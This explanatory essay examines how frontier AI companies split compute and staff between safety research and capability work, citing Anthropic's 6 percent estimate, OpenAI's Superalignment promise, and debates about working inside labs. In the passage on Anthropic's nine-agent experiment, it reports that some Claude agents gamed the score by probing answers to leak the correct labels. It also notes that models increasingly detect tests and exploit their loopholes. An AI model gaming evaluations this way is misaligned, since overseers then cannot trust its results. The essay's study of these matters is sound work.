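# How AI companies balance safety research against commercial capability development

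## What do safety research and capability work compete for inside an AI company?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI, and they also employ people to study how it could go wrong. Both the developers and the safety researchers work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering questions about a photograph. The two groups also draw on the same money. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, announced in May that investors had put $65 billion into the company, and said the money would go to safety research, computing power for customers, and its products and partnerships.

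### The companies and their money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions, business services and advertising. In December 2026 it counted 1.2 billion weekly users, including 100 million paying subscribers, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI筹备IPO* (凤凰网, 2026). Its revenue ran at about $50 billion a year, but it expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026 and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

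Anthropic built its position on business customers, and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

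Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and announced plans to raise another $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta pays for its models with advertising revenue from Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing and also rents out chips. Safe Superintelligence, led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, relies on investors' money. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and had no product when the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in July, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

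These differences affect how much pressure customers put on the research budget. Google and Meta can fund AI research with profits from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to fund it with revenue from their models or money from investors. A company without a product has no customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research.

### Two kinds of research on the same models

A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does something useful. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text and other data, then refine it for particular tasks, which is called post-training. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as when chips compute the answer to a customer's question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting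 models use more computing power at inference, where they work through intermediate steps before answering. Better answers can therefore require more computing power each time someone asks a question, in addition to what training used.

Capability research is meant to make models do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. That harm may come from a user who wants help with a crime, or from the model itself if training has left it with goals its developers did not intend.

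Much safety research is applied work whose results are needed for a product. Before a release, for example, testers check whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule this out in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. One common safeguard is a misuse filter, a program that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

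Fundamental safety research seeks general understanding and is not tied to a product or release. For example, a researcher might study how a model internally represents the idea of deception. The result may eventually lead to a lie detector for AI models, or to nothing. Applied work has a deadline and usually a manager who needs the answer. Without these, fundamental work is easier to postpone when resources run short elsewhere.

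### Why chips are the clearest case

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of the contested resources to track, because a chip does one job at a time and a company can count the hours spent on each. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses. Some of it serves customers. Some goes to capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The rest goes to safety research, where a team might, for instance, train a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether a detection method finds it. The compute used for capability and safety experiments together makes up a company's research compute.

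Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the constraint in one line:

x + s + i = 1

Gan's model divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and inference for customers, so a larger share for safety means a smaller share for at least one of the other two. The starting allocation is 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent would take either a tenth of the compute used for capability research or a ninth of the compute used for customers. This split is an assumption, and companies disclose little about how they actually divide their compute.

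The equation describes shares of compute, but the total also grows. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share has twice as much compute half a year later. Safety research can therefore gain chips without taking any that other teams already have. But those teams had plans for the new chips too, so they still lose something when safety research gets them.

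Anthropic's account of its own operations fits this picture. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Gan, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another, and says it directs this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. To make its chips interchangeable, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to four makes of chip across several cloud providers, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). This interchangeability has limits, and Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated machines that suit them poorly.

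Even a rich company can't easily avoid choosing between safety research and capability work by buying more chips, because its supply of compute is close to fixed over a few months. Anthropic's contracts for more compute and infrastructure come to at least $542 billion and could reach $567 billion, but some of them start only between 2028 and 2031, and the company reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell their own AI products, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

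SpaceX faces the same choice in allocating its data centers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX describes using them both for its own AI, including training Grok 5, and for outside customers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for part of that capacity. SpaceX cannot use a chip to train Grok or test its safety while Anthropic is using it, so the payment gives a rough idea of what SpaceX receives for giving up those uses.

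AI companies have a strong incentive to use their scarce compute to serve paying customers instead of for research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, or a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute. The compute that serves customers earns more than this ratio suggests, because the $5.6 billion also covers research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a December 2026 memo to staff that the more efficient the company becomes with its compute, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, 2026). Neither safety experiments nor capability experiments bring in revenue while they run, but a successful capability experiment may become next year's product.

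Real work is harder to sort into the three uses than it looks from the equation. For example, a misuse filter that checks every request runs whenever the model does, so its cost is counted with the cost of serving customers, even though its purpose is safety.

### People, time, attention and permission to publish

Few people can design an experiment on a frontier model, run it across thousands of chips and tell a real effect from a software bug. Safety and capability research require much the same skills, so both teams try to hire the same candidates. They also compete for computing power, without which even a fully staffed safety team can run few experiments. Compute costs more than salaries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compiled the 2025 accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that in the months covered each spent between two and a half and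 three times as much on research compute as on staff.

Calendar time is scarcest just before a release. Testing is most informative when the model is nearly finished, which is also when the company is most eager to start selling it and a rival may release first. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers presumably need more time to reach the same confidence as a few years ago.

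Leaders can look closely at only a limited number of projects, and what they ask about shapes what staff propose. In his memo, Brockman told OpenAI's employees to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to plan around six months rather than two years, since "two years is an eternity in AI". Applied safety work can often meet that standard, because a model that fails its tests is hard to sell, but fundamental safety research fits it badly. The memo did leave room for long-term investment, and the examples Constantin reports are drug development and staying at the frontier of reasoning models. Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. The memo shows that OpenAI's managers will ask about revenue first, but not that they have decided to cut safety research.

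Safety researchers and the commercial side can disagree about what to publish, even though permission to publish isn't a limited resource that gets used up. Safety researchers have good reason to publish, because outsiders can then check their results and other companies can apply them to their own models. But a paper on making a model safer may also disclose how the company trained that model, which the commercial side would rather keep from rivals. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, while a company that keeps a method secret can still publish it later.

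### Rivals, complements, or the same work

Safety research and capability work often compete, but making a model safer doesn't always make it worse, and safety research sometimes makes models more capable.

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a company loses by making a model safer. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 test problems before safety training and 88 after. The tax is two problems. It could also be a 3 percent increase in the cost of each answer from running a filter, or a month's delay to a release for testing. The tax is negative if safety training improves performance, for example by teaching the model to follow instructions more closely so that it solves 92 problems. These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on the method.

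A capability externality is an increase in general capability that results from safety research. In economics, an externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Unlike the alignment tax, which compares two versions of one model, a capability externality concerns the effect of research on AI technology as a whole, including other companies' models once the finding spreads. A company that keeps the finding to itself gains a capability edge, or technical advantage over its rivals. But people who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can learn to control it see the added capability as cancelling part of the safety gain.

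Safety research and capability work conflict when they need the same chips at the same time, or when a filter meant to stop poisoners also blocks a chemistry teacher. They are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 probably worked this way, since without them the companies would have had to hold back new models or release them at greater risk. Capability research can also help safety research, because some failures appear only in sufficiently capable models.

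Some projects are both safety research and capability work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would rate highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people intend, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer's chips are doing training or inference, but that it is harder to tell whether a job is safety or capability research, and that genuine safety work sometimes makes models more capable. Three of the 13 versions of safety research in Gan's model also speed up capability.

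That ambiguity leaves room for safetywashing, the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. It also complicates budgeting for an honest company. When a project makes a model both safer and more capable, someone has to decide whether the chips it uses count toward the safety budget or the capability budget.

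## Why do safety research at a company that builds frontier models?

Safety researchers can work for universities, nonprofits and governments, which don't sell AI models. The main argument for working at an AI company instead is that safety research needs the strongest models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic called this a major reason for its existence.

### The argument for working inside

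Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, so researchers can't fully study them in weaker ones.
2. Researchers outside the companies don't have enough access to the strongest models.
3. A company adopts a safety method sooner if the people who developed it work there.
4. Frontier models cost so much that only a company with commercial revenue can keep building them, and the same revenue pays for the safety research.

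If all four are true, at least some safety researchers should work for a company that builds frontier models and sells them.

The claim about dangers in strong models has held up well. Anthropic expected that some of the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level. It also pointed out that some safety methods can't be tested on small models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer, so they must be able to argue well. Another worry in 2023 was that models might become aware of being in training and behave differently as a result. By September 2026, models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", as Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, put it in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

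Researchers outside AI companies have some access to models. They can pay to use Claude, as anyone can, or download open-weight models and study their inner workings. But they usually can't examine a frontier model partway through its training, or retrain it to see what changes. Some experiments require this kind of access, though many don't.

Anthropic argued that doing safety research isn't enough, and that someone also has to build the results into real systems quickly. This is plausible for a company's own models. But the independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, asked why other companies would take notice of safety work that Anthropic published. Anthropic's defenders often add that a careful company raises its rivals' standards, but that depends on how the rivals respond to competition.

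Anthropic's 2023 essay omits the premise about revenue. The argument needs that premise because Anthropic, unlike Google, has no other business to pay for its models. Matuschak's other objection applies here. He wrote that the company's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to speed up, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist those incentives.

Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off". Safety research that requires frontier models might hasten the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working with outdated models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and held off releasing it. The company began to release Claude once the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

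### Nine AI agents and a safety problem

A newer version of the argument is that strong models can do some of the safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Anthropic tested a small part of this idea in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). The researchers studied how a weaker teacher can train a stronger student, a problem people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. They used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it could learn only from the teacher's unreliable judgments.

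The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student a training method recovers:

recovered gap = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent. A method that brings the student to 70 percent has recovered half the gap. (These percentages are invented.)

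Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of them recovered 23 percent of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could write code, train models, submit its predictions for scoring and read the other copies' posts on a shared forum. Anthropic gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction, but no fixed procedure. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies had recovered 97 percent of the gap, at a total cost of about $18,000.

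The 97 percent result is impressive but needs careful interpretation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the agents could submit unlimited attempts against the same test questions, which made it possible to keep whichever attempt happened to score best. Some agents also cheated. They changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

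It is fairer to judge the methods by whether they work elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 percent on coding problems, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied it poorly, and they had tried only one method.

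The experiment shows that strong models can speed up safety research when a computer can score the result. Much safety research can't be scored this way. For example, nobody has a reliable formula for whether a model is honest. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good measurements will become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

The study is weaker evidence for doing safety research at Anthropic. The teacher and student models were both small and open-weight, Anthropic published the code and data, and customers could buy access to Claude Opus 4.6. A university group with $18,000 could have done most of the work. Only the trial on the company's own training system required an insider, and it showed no clear gain.

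A later experiment by Anthropic is better evidence for inside access. The company gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap between the early model's score and a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because they did not have the unfinished model. But Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and it did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

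### The argument for leaving

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety researchers at these companies do more harm than good. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) One of his reasons is that a visible safety team lends the company credibility, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

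Some evidence supports the effect on recruiting. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic benefited most as AI workers looked for employers who took the risks seriously. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, was among those who moved there from OpenAI. He went on to co-author the paper on the nine-agent experiment, so in his case the company's reputation also brought in safety research.

Ellen also argues that safety work speeds up product development, because tools for inspecting and correcting a model help engineers turn it into something people will buy. Anthropic agrees that safety methods are often commercially valuable but sees this as an advantage, because companies then have a reason to invest in them. They disagree less about the facts than about whether it is better to have a safer model sooner or a more dangerous one later.

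Managers can also assign a safety researcher to product work, and the researcher must comply or lose the job. Almost any employer has this power, so its importance depends on how often managers use it. Ellen had heard second-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini models, but he said he could not confirm it.

His most sweeping claim is that safety research can't catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex. If that's right, the same research would be futile at a nonprofit too, and the only useful course would be to stop developing the models.

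80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, replied that a job at an AI company can be the best step for some people, even if the job is outside the safety team. Another reader argued that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, less careful people will take them. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as an individual one. If a whole community stopped recommending the jobs, it would also withdraw its endorsement, which no single applicant can do. The argument that someone less careful will take the job is also weaker for people with rare skills, because the company would struggle to replace them. But losing them would also set back its safety research.

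The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was leaving capability research, having spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

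Nolan reports that two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger and Marks don't seem to disagree much with Coxon about how large the risk is, and the harder question is whether staying at Anthropic reduces it.

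Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team and co-authored the experiment with the nine agents, left in late August to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that a company could lose control of its models without the public knowing, and that political support for slowing down is unlikely while outsiders can't see what is happening. He wants companies to disclose more and submit to independent assessments. He accepts that access to frontier models matters, but wants to get that access for people the companies don't employ.

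In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns of motivated reasoning, and says that for years he played down the danger because he wanted to continue his own work.

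Bengio offers an alternative employer in LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That's a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic spent about as much on compute every three or four days in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that compute was presumably not for safety research, so the comparison exaggerates the difference for a safety researcher. Still, a researcher there whose experiments need a frontier model would probably have to give up those experiments or depend on a company's permission.

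### Joining despite the doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts most of the critics' worries, but he still left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try to build it.

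Carlsmith considers separately whether Anthropic makes the world better and whether his working there does, two questions that critics often treat as one. He thinks Anthropic probably does make the world better, because a frontier company can study dangerous behavior in its own models, publish the evidence and support regulation. He judges that this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks his working there could make the world better even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, since a particular job can push against the institution's general direction.

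Carlsmith also responds to the objection that people worried about AI should focus on restraining the companies from outside. He supports restraint, but says a pause would help mostly by giving safety research more time, so someone has to do the research as well. He has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

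Some of his precautions are practical. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to quit. If he can't write as much or as openly as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

He points out the weakest part of his case himself. Many of the good things a frontier company could do would cost it money, and he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do them when the cost is high. For instance, publishing evidence that its own model is dangerous would be most valuable when the company most wanted to sell that model.

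He is also uncomfortable with the hope that AI will do the safety research. He says the current plan is either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and that people will find it increasingly hard to check those systems' work. The nine agents' tricks were a mild example of this difficulty, on a problem chosen because it was easy to score.

Carlsmith's position seems the most reasonable of these, because it makes the decision depend on the job. Someone has to write the document that shapes Claude, and that person will have more influence inside Anthropic than outside it. The case for working there is much weaker for a researcher whose experiments would run just as well on a model anyone can download.

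### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has tried to do frontier research without customers. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded it in June 2024, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. The company still has to divide its chips between safety and capability research.

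Relying on investors alone gets harder at the scale of the largest companies. The company's $7 billion would have covered Anthropic's spending on compute for less than four months at its second-quarter rate. Investors also expect a return eventually, so relying on them may only postpone the commercial pressure. Until a company releases a product, it also has no users who benefit from its safety methods.

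Sutskever has become less firm about the plan. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was good to be free of day-to-day market competition. But he said the company might change course, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 was meant to increase the company's compute tenfold, and the following month Globes reported that the company might soon unveil a language model.

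## How much do AI companies put into safety research?

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. This is the best current figure for a frontier company, but it covers only about a week and depends heavily on what counts as safety research. OpenAI once promised a larger share, 20 percent, to a single safety problem, but people familiar with the team working on it say the team never received close to that much.

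### What Anthropic's 6 percent measures

Anthropic published the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together, known in the field as pacing. Outsiders need something to measure to tell whether a company is slowing down. Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. It described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

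Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes chips that serve customers. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research (an invented figure), safety work would have used 3 percent of all its compute. Gan's model of a developer's compute starts with 5 percent of the total for safety and 50 percent for capability research. Safety therefore gets 5/55 of research compute, or about 9 percent, so Anthropic's estimate is about a third lower than the share in Gan's model.

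Even a small share of Anthropic's compute costs a lot of money. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, 6 percent of the research half would be $168 million.

A single week may also be unusual. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, so the shares can change quickly. Suppose safety teams use 6 of 100 research chips and a large training run uses 40. If the company moves those 40 chips to serving customers when the run ends, the safety teams' share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though they still have 6 chips. A week of heavy testing before a release could also raise the share. Figures for many weeks would show much more about the company's priorities, especially if they included the weeks just before a release.

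A share of compute is also different from a share of effort, because pretraining a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, while some safety work takes very few. The document that Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write mostly takes people's time, and the experiment with nine AI agents cost about $18,000. Safety researchers could therefore make up well over 6 percent of Anthropic's research staff. A single figure for safety work also combines applied and fundamental research. A company could raise that figure by testing each new model more thoroughly while cutting the fundamental research that has no deadline.

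Anthropic's share can't stand in for the rest of the industry either. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI, for instance, published an estimate that OpenAI was using around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But the total doesn't show how much went to safety. When Anthropic introduced its measurements, it said that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would require a safety share from each company, based on the same definitions and preferably covering the same weeks.

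### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the problem. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

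The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Chips the company obtained later didn't count. If its compute then doubled every year, that fifth would be 10 percent of the total after one year, 5 percent after two, and 1.25 percent after four. In a headline, the South China Morning Post nevertheless described the project as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which sounds like a share that grows with the company.

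The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Fortune's Jeremy Kahn quoted a source who said nobody had told the team how to calculate its 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 without breaking its promise.

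In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not only to the new team, because it expected many teams to contribute. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI therefore meant the 20 percent for a narrower purpose than the safety work in Anthropic's estimate.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocations fell far short of that share. Between reviews, researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, for new projects, but the sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including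 chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

The refusals are more informative than the percentage alone, because a team with 3 percent of a company's chips may have all it needs if its experiments are small. This team asked for more and didn't get it. It did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the same problem Anthropic later gave to its nine agents. But one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

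Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. In November 2023, Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that access to compute got worse after this, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean that even the chief scientist's support wasn't enough to make OpenAI honor its promise.

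Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024), Hetzner wrote that Leike had accused OpenAI of breaking its 20 percent promise. The remarks Kahn quotes describe a shortage of compute but don't mention the promise.

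The case against OpenAI rests largely on anonymous sources, and people close to a team may be inclined to think it deserved more. But the sources agreed on the main point, Leike's public complaint fits their account, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later investigated and put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI probably gave the team compute far more slowly than most readers of its announcement would have expected. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because it disbanded the team with more than three of the four years left.

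Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they planned to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. This was largely a move from fundamental to applied safety research, which a company can make without changing the share of compute it reports for safety. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Safety-adjacent projects could include a great deal of ordinary product work.

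### The call for a third

In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, Bengio and co-authors proposed a higher target. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

It is tempting to line up the three figures as 6, 20 and 33 percent, but they measure different things.

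| Figure | Share of what? | For what? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Research compute in one week of July 2026 | Safety work | Company's estimate |
| OpenAI, 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Promise, reportedly far from met |
| Bengio and co-authors, at least 33% | AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | Proposal |

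A research budget includes salaries as well as compute. If safety research uses relatively more people and fewer chips than capability research, its share of the budget will be higher than its share of compute. Ethical use also covers more than safety, so a company could count more projects toward the target.

To raise safety research from 6 percent of its research compute to a third without adding chips, Anthropic would have to increase it more than fivefold. The rest of its research compute would have to shrink by almost 30 percent, from 94 percent of the total to 67 percent. The company could also take chips from customers, though who should give up the compute is a separate dispute. A company that only wanted to report a third could simply count more of its work as safety research.

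### How the same chips can produce different percentages

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen have designed a way for companies to report how they use their compute. Their purpose is to make a slowdown verifiable by tracking how much compute goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give this example of what a company might disclose:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
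|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real company. Suppose that all of the "other research" is safety research. It uses 4 percent of the company's compute, and research as a whole uses 68 percent, so safety gets 4/68, or 5.9 percent, of research compute. This happens to be close to Anthropic's measured 6 percent, but it isn't evidence for that figure.

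The company could instead count its misuse classifiers as safety research, since they exist to prevent harm. Adding their 4 points to both the safety compute and the research total gives 8/72, or 11.1 percent. This nearly doubles the reported share without changing how the company uses its compute.

Next, suppose the company leaves the classifiers out but relabels a fifth of its capability research as safety research. A fifth of 64 is 12.8, so the safety total rises from 4 to 16.8. The research total stays at 68, so the safety share becomes 24.7 percent.

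| What the company counts as safety research | Calculation | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Other research only | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |
| Other research and a fifth of capability research | 16.8 / 68 | 24.7% |

Relabeling about 29 percent of the capability research would bring the company to a third, again without changing a single experiment.

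The classifiers are the easier case. Designing a better filter is research and belongs in the research total, but running one on customers' requests is a safety measure, not research. A company that spends heavily on running filters deserves credit, which it can get by reporting that spending on a separate line, as in Dean and Larsen's example.

Relabeling capability research as safety research is harder to judge, because some projects serve both purposes and the new label is sometimes accurate. Managers who apply it may sincerely believe it. A company could reach 24.7 percent through many such defensible decisions, without anyone intending to mislead the public.

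Dean and Larsen count research as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research. But their "other research" category leaves out safety work that makes models more capable, and it can include research that has little to do with either safety or capabilities, such as work on a narrow product feature. So the example company's true safety share could be higher or lower than 5.9 percent.

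Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that doubtful cases should count as capability research. They want a definition that would let a limit on capability compute slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get around it. They also want one that reasonable experts can apply without constant disagreement. If a reviewer mistakes a harmless project for capability research, the company loses some of its compute allowance. They consider the opposite mistake worse because it lets the company keep accelerating AI progress despite the limit.

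They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be a much simpler rule that meets their requirements. They reject it partly because they want companies to be free to spend their remaining compute on safety. Under their compromise, a limit on capability compute, a safety project that also made models more capable would use up part of the company's allowance. The limit could therefore discourage the kind of safety research that is easiest to justify commercially.

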